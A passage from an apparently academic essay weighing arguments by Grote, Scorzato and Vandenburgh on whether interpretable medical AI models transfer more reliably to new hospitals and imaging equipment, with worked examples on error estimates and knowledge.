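Opacity matters more when developers try to foresee such failures. Grote argues that to judge how a model will generalise, they need to know which variables it uses and how these interact. They also need facts from outside the model, such as how the patients have changed. He describes a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers set single variables to zero to see how the prediction changed, and tested the network on related targets such as known biomarkers. He considers these checks useful but thinks the network has too many variables for them to guarantee stable performance. For many diseases, doctors also don't know which associations are causal, so they can't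 always say which variables a model should use.

A reliabilist could respond by asking for trials in more hospitals and approving the model only for places like those. That would meet much of the objection, though it would limit where the model could be used. Grote finds computational reliabilism too vague about how much evidence is enough. Its formal definition requires a reliable system to be more likely than an unreliable one to give a trustworthy result. A new model that is right 60% of the time might therefore count as reliable if the old one was right 55% of the time. Grote wants explicit thresholds for accuracy and robustness.

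Grote favours partly interpretable networks, including one that examines breast X-rays by comparing them with typical cases. Radiologists helped to train it by marking the edges of lesions. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote acknowledges that it is unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, or whether its design gives developers better control. Even if interpretable models turn out to be less accurate, he would prefer a model with stable performance and reasonably well-known workings to one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. That preference is sensible, but it combines two properties that don't always occur together, since the workings of "Follow B" are fully known but its performance is not at all stable.

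Critics warn that preferring interpretable models to more accurate ones could be a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues in response that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this into account. A model that doctors refuse to use helps no patients, however well it transfers, which is a reason to want interpretability even if it has no effect on transfer.

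### What an error estimate assumes

Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that good test results alone can never establish reliability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data but predict different outcomes for the next case, so every estimate of error assumes something about which models to take seriously. Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. A network's confidence is also a poor guide to its reliability, because it tends to become more exaggerated the further an input is from the training data.

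On this account, researchers estimate the error of a prediction by choosing the rival models that deserve consideration, then working out how uncertain the prediction is given those rivals. Physicists usually agree on the rivals because their theories cover many phenomena with few assumptions. A deep network can have billions of parameters, and nobody knows which details of its training affect its answers, so all of them count as assumptions. A model with more assumptions has more rivals that are no more complex than it is, which makes the error estimate wider and less certain.

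Scorzato defines interpretability as the inverse of this complexity. The shorter the full list of assumptions needed to reproduce a model's outputs, stated in terms of things people can measure, the more interpretable the model. A plausible estimate of reliability therefore requires interpretability. Interpretability doesn't require people to follow every calculation. A computer may perform millions of operations to apply a theory in physics, but a few equations determine the result.

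Scorzato's definition doesn't quite measure what people understand. The scrambled version of "follow A" gives the same answers as the plain rule, so its shortest description is just as short. The scrambled version would therefore seem highly interpretable by this definition, even if nobody had found that description.

The argument is right that simple models have an advantage in new settings. Scientists usually state where a theory applies in terms of measurable features, so a user can decline to predict outside that range. A hospital could similarly restrict the ward-code rule to settings where the code refers to the ward for suspected cases. Such a restriction is much harder to write for a network whose features nobody has identified.

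But "precondition" is too strong where people can test the model on a sample from the new setting. If a model is right for 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen patients at a hospital, its accuracy there is probably within about two points of 90%, however complex the model is. This holds only if later patients resemble those 1,000, but a readable model depends on this too. Scorzato also exempts uses in which someone checks each result independently, as when a network suggests possible drugs for later testing.

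Even if we accept the argument in full, it makes interpretability a requirement for credible claims about transfer. "Follow B" easily meets that requirement, because it makes so few assumptions that a doctor at the new hospital could check them in a minute and find that one is false.

### Being right in nearby situations

Another argument makes transfer a condition of knowledge. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief about the time. Most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute later. Many explain this with a safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong.

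Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the condition to models. Let *w* be the actual situation, *w*′ another possible one and d(*w*, *w*′) the difference between them. An answer that a model gives in *w* is safe if

the same answer is correct in every *w*′ where the model gives it and d(*w*, *w*′) < ε

Vandenburgh argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. High accuracy is not enough, since a program that labels everyone healthy can be highly accurate when a disease is rare.

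One example is a model that detects COVID-19 but mistakes a related disease, SARS, for it. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. At a hospital with 200 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, 99.5% of its positive answers are right. At a hospital with the same number of COVID-19 patients but 100 SARS patients, a third are wrong. Even the correct diagnoses at the second hospital are unsafe, because each of those patients could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests counting a situation as nearby if it is likely enough given the model's output. On this view, the same answer to the same scan can give a doctor knowledge at one hospital but not at another.

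To be safe, a model only needs to handle the shifts and attacks that people can expect where they use it. Similarly, a mule painted to look like a zebra could fool zoo visitors, but they can still recognise zebras at a zoo where nobody is trying to trick them.

Nor does safety demand interpretability. Vandenburgh describes a program that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant value *y*, again 0 or 1, and calculates

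*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

The program answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. It is always right, because *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0 and at least 1 whenever *x* is 1. Yet an explanation of it would reasonably mention *y*, which looks like a fault. So an irrelevant feature in a model is a warning that someone should follow up by looking for nearby cases where the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they edited X-rays.

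It is hard to say which situations count as nearby. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, almost every pixel of the X-ray may change, although the situation is hardly different. Vandenburgh grants that no existing technical measure of distance captures this sense of nearness. Safety is also a stricter standard than much of medicine needs. A blood marker that is right for 80% of patients rarely gives a doctor knowledge of the diagnosis, but it can still be a good reason to order another test. Safety is most relevant when people intend to act on a model's answer without checking further.

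### Evidence about a setting that nobody can sample

Suppose a hospital network will replace its X-ray machines in five years with a design that does not exist yet, and wants to know whether its pneumonia model will still work. Its archive contains images from ten earlier designs, so developers can train models on nine and test them on the tenth, repeating this for each design. An opaque neural network averages 93% in these tests and a readable model averages 89%.

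A reliabilist could accept the ten results as a history of use, together with robustness tests, expert judgement and a plan to monitor the model later. That record would favour the opaque network, but ten designs is a small sample. Even if the network passed on all ten, and the next design were drawn at random from the same population, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty passes with no failures would lower that bound to about 10%. These bounds may not apply to an entirely new kind of machine, because it may not resemble a random draw from that population.

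Krishnan's argument would allow any other method that achieves the same end, such as training on simulated images from many imaginary machines. Simulated images could be the second sample in Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition. But they assume that such samples are at least moderately likely to occur, which nobody can check for a machine that has not been designed. Vandenburgh's condition has the same gap because it covers only changes people have some reason to expect.

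Grote's position requires evidence about what the models rely on. If the readable model uses cloudy areas in the lungs, doctors have a medical reason to expect these to appear on any machine that can image lungs, but they have no such reason if it uses a metal token in the corner. Scorzato's position would also require a written list of assumptions, including the range of image sharpness and exposure in which the model applies, and a rule that the model gives no diagnosis outside that range.

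The archive could help settle part of this disagreement. For each past change of machine, researchers could give inspectors the models trained on earlier images and ask which would fail on the new ones. Other forecasters would make the same predictions from the models' test records alone. If the inspectors predicted failures better, reliabilists would have reason to add inspection to their list of evidence, as Durán and Jongsma allow. If they did no better, the case for interpretable models in this task would have to rest on other benefits, such as helping doctors decide when to overrule a diagnosis. The researchers would have to classify the models as readable or opaque before learning which ones had transferred.
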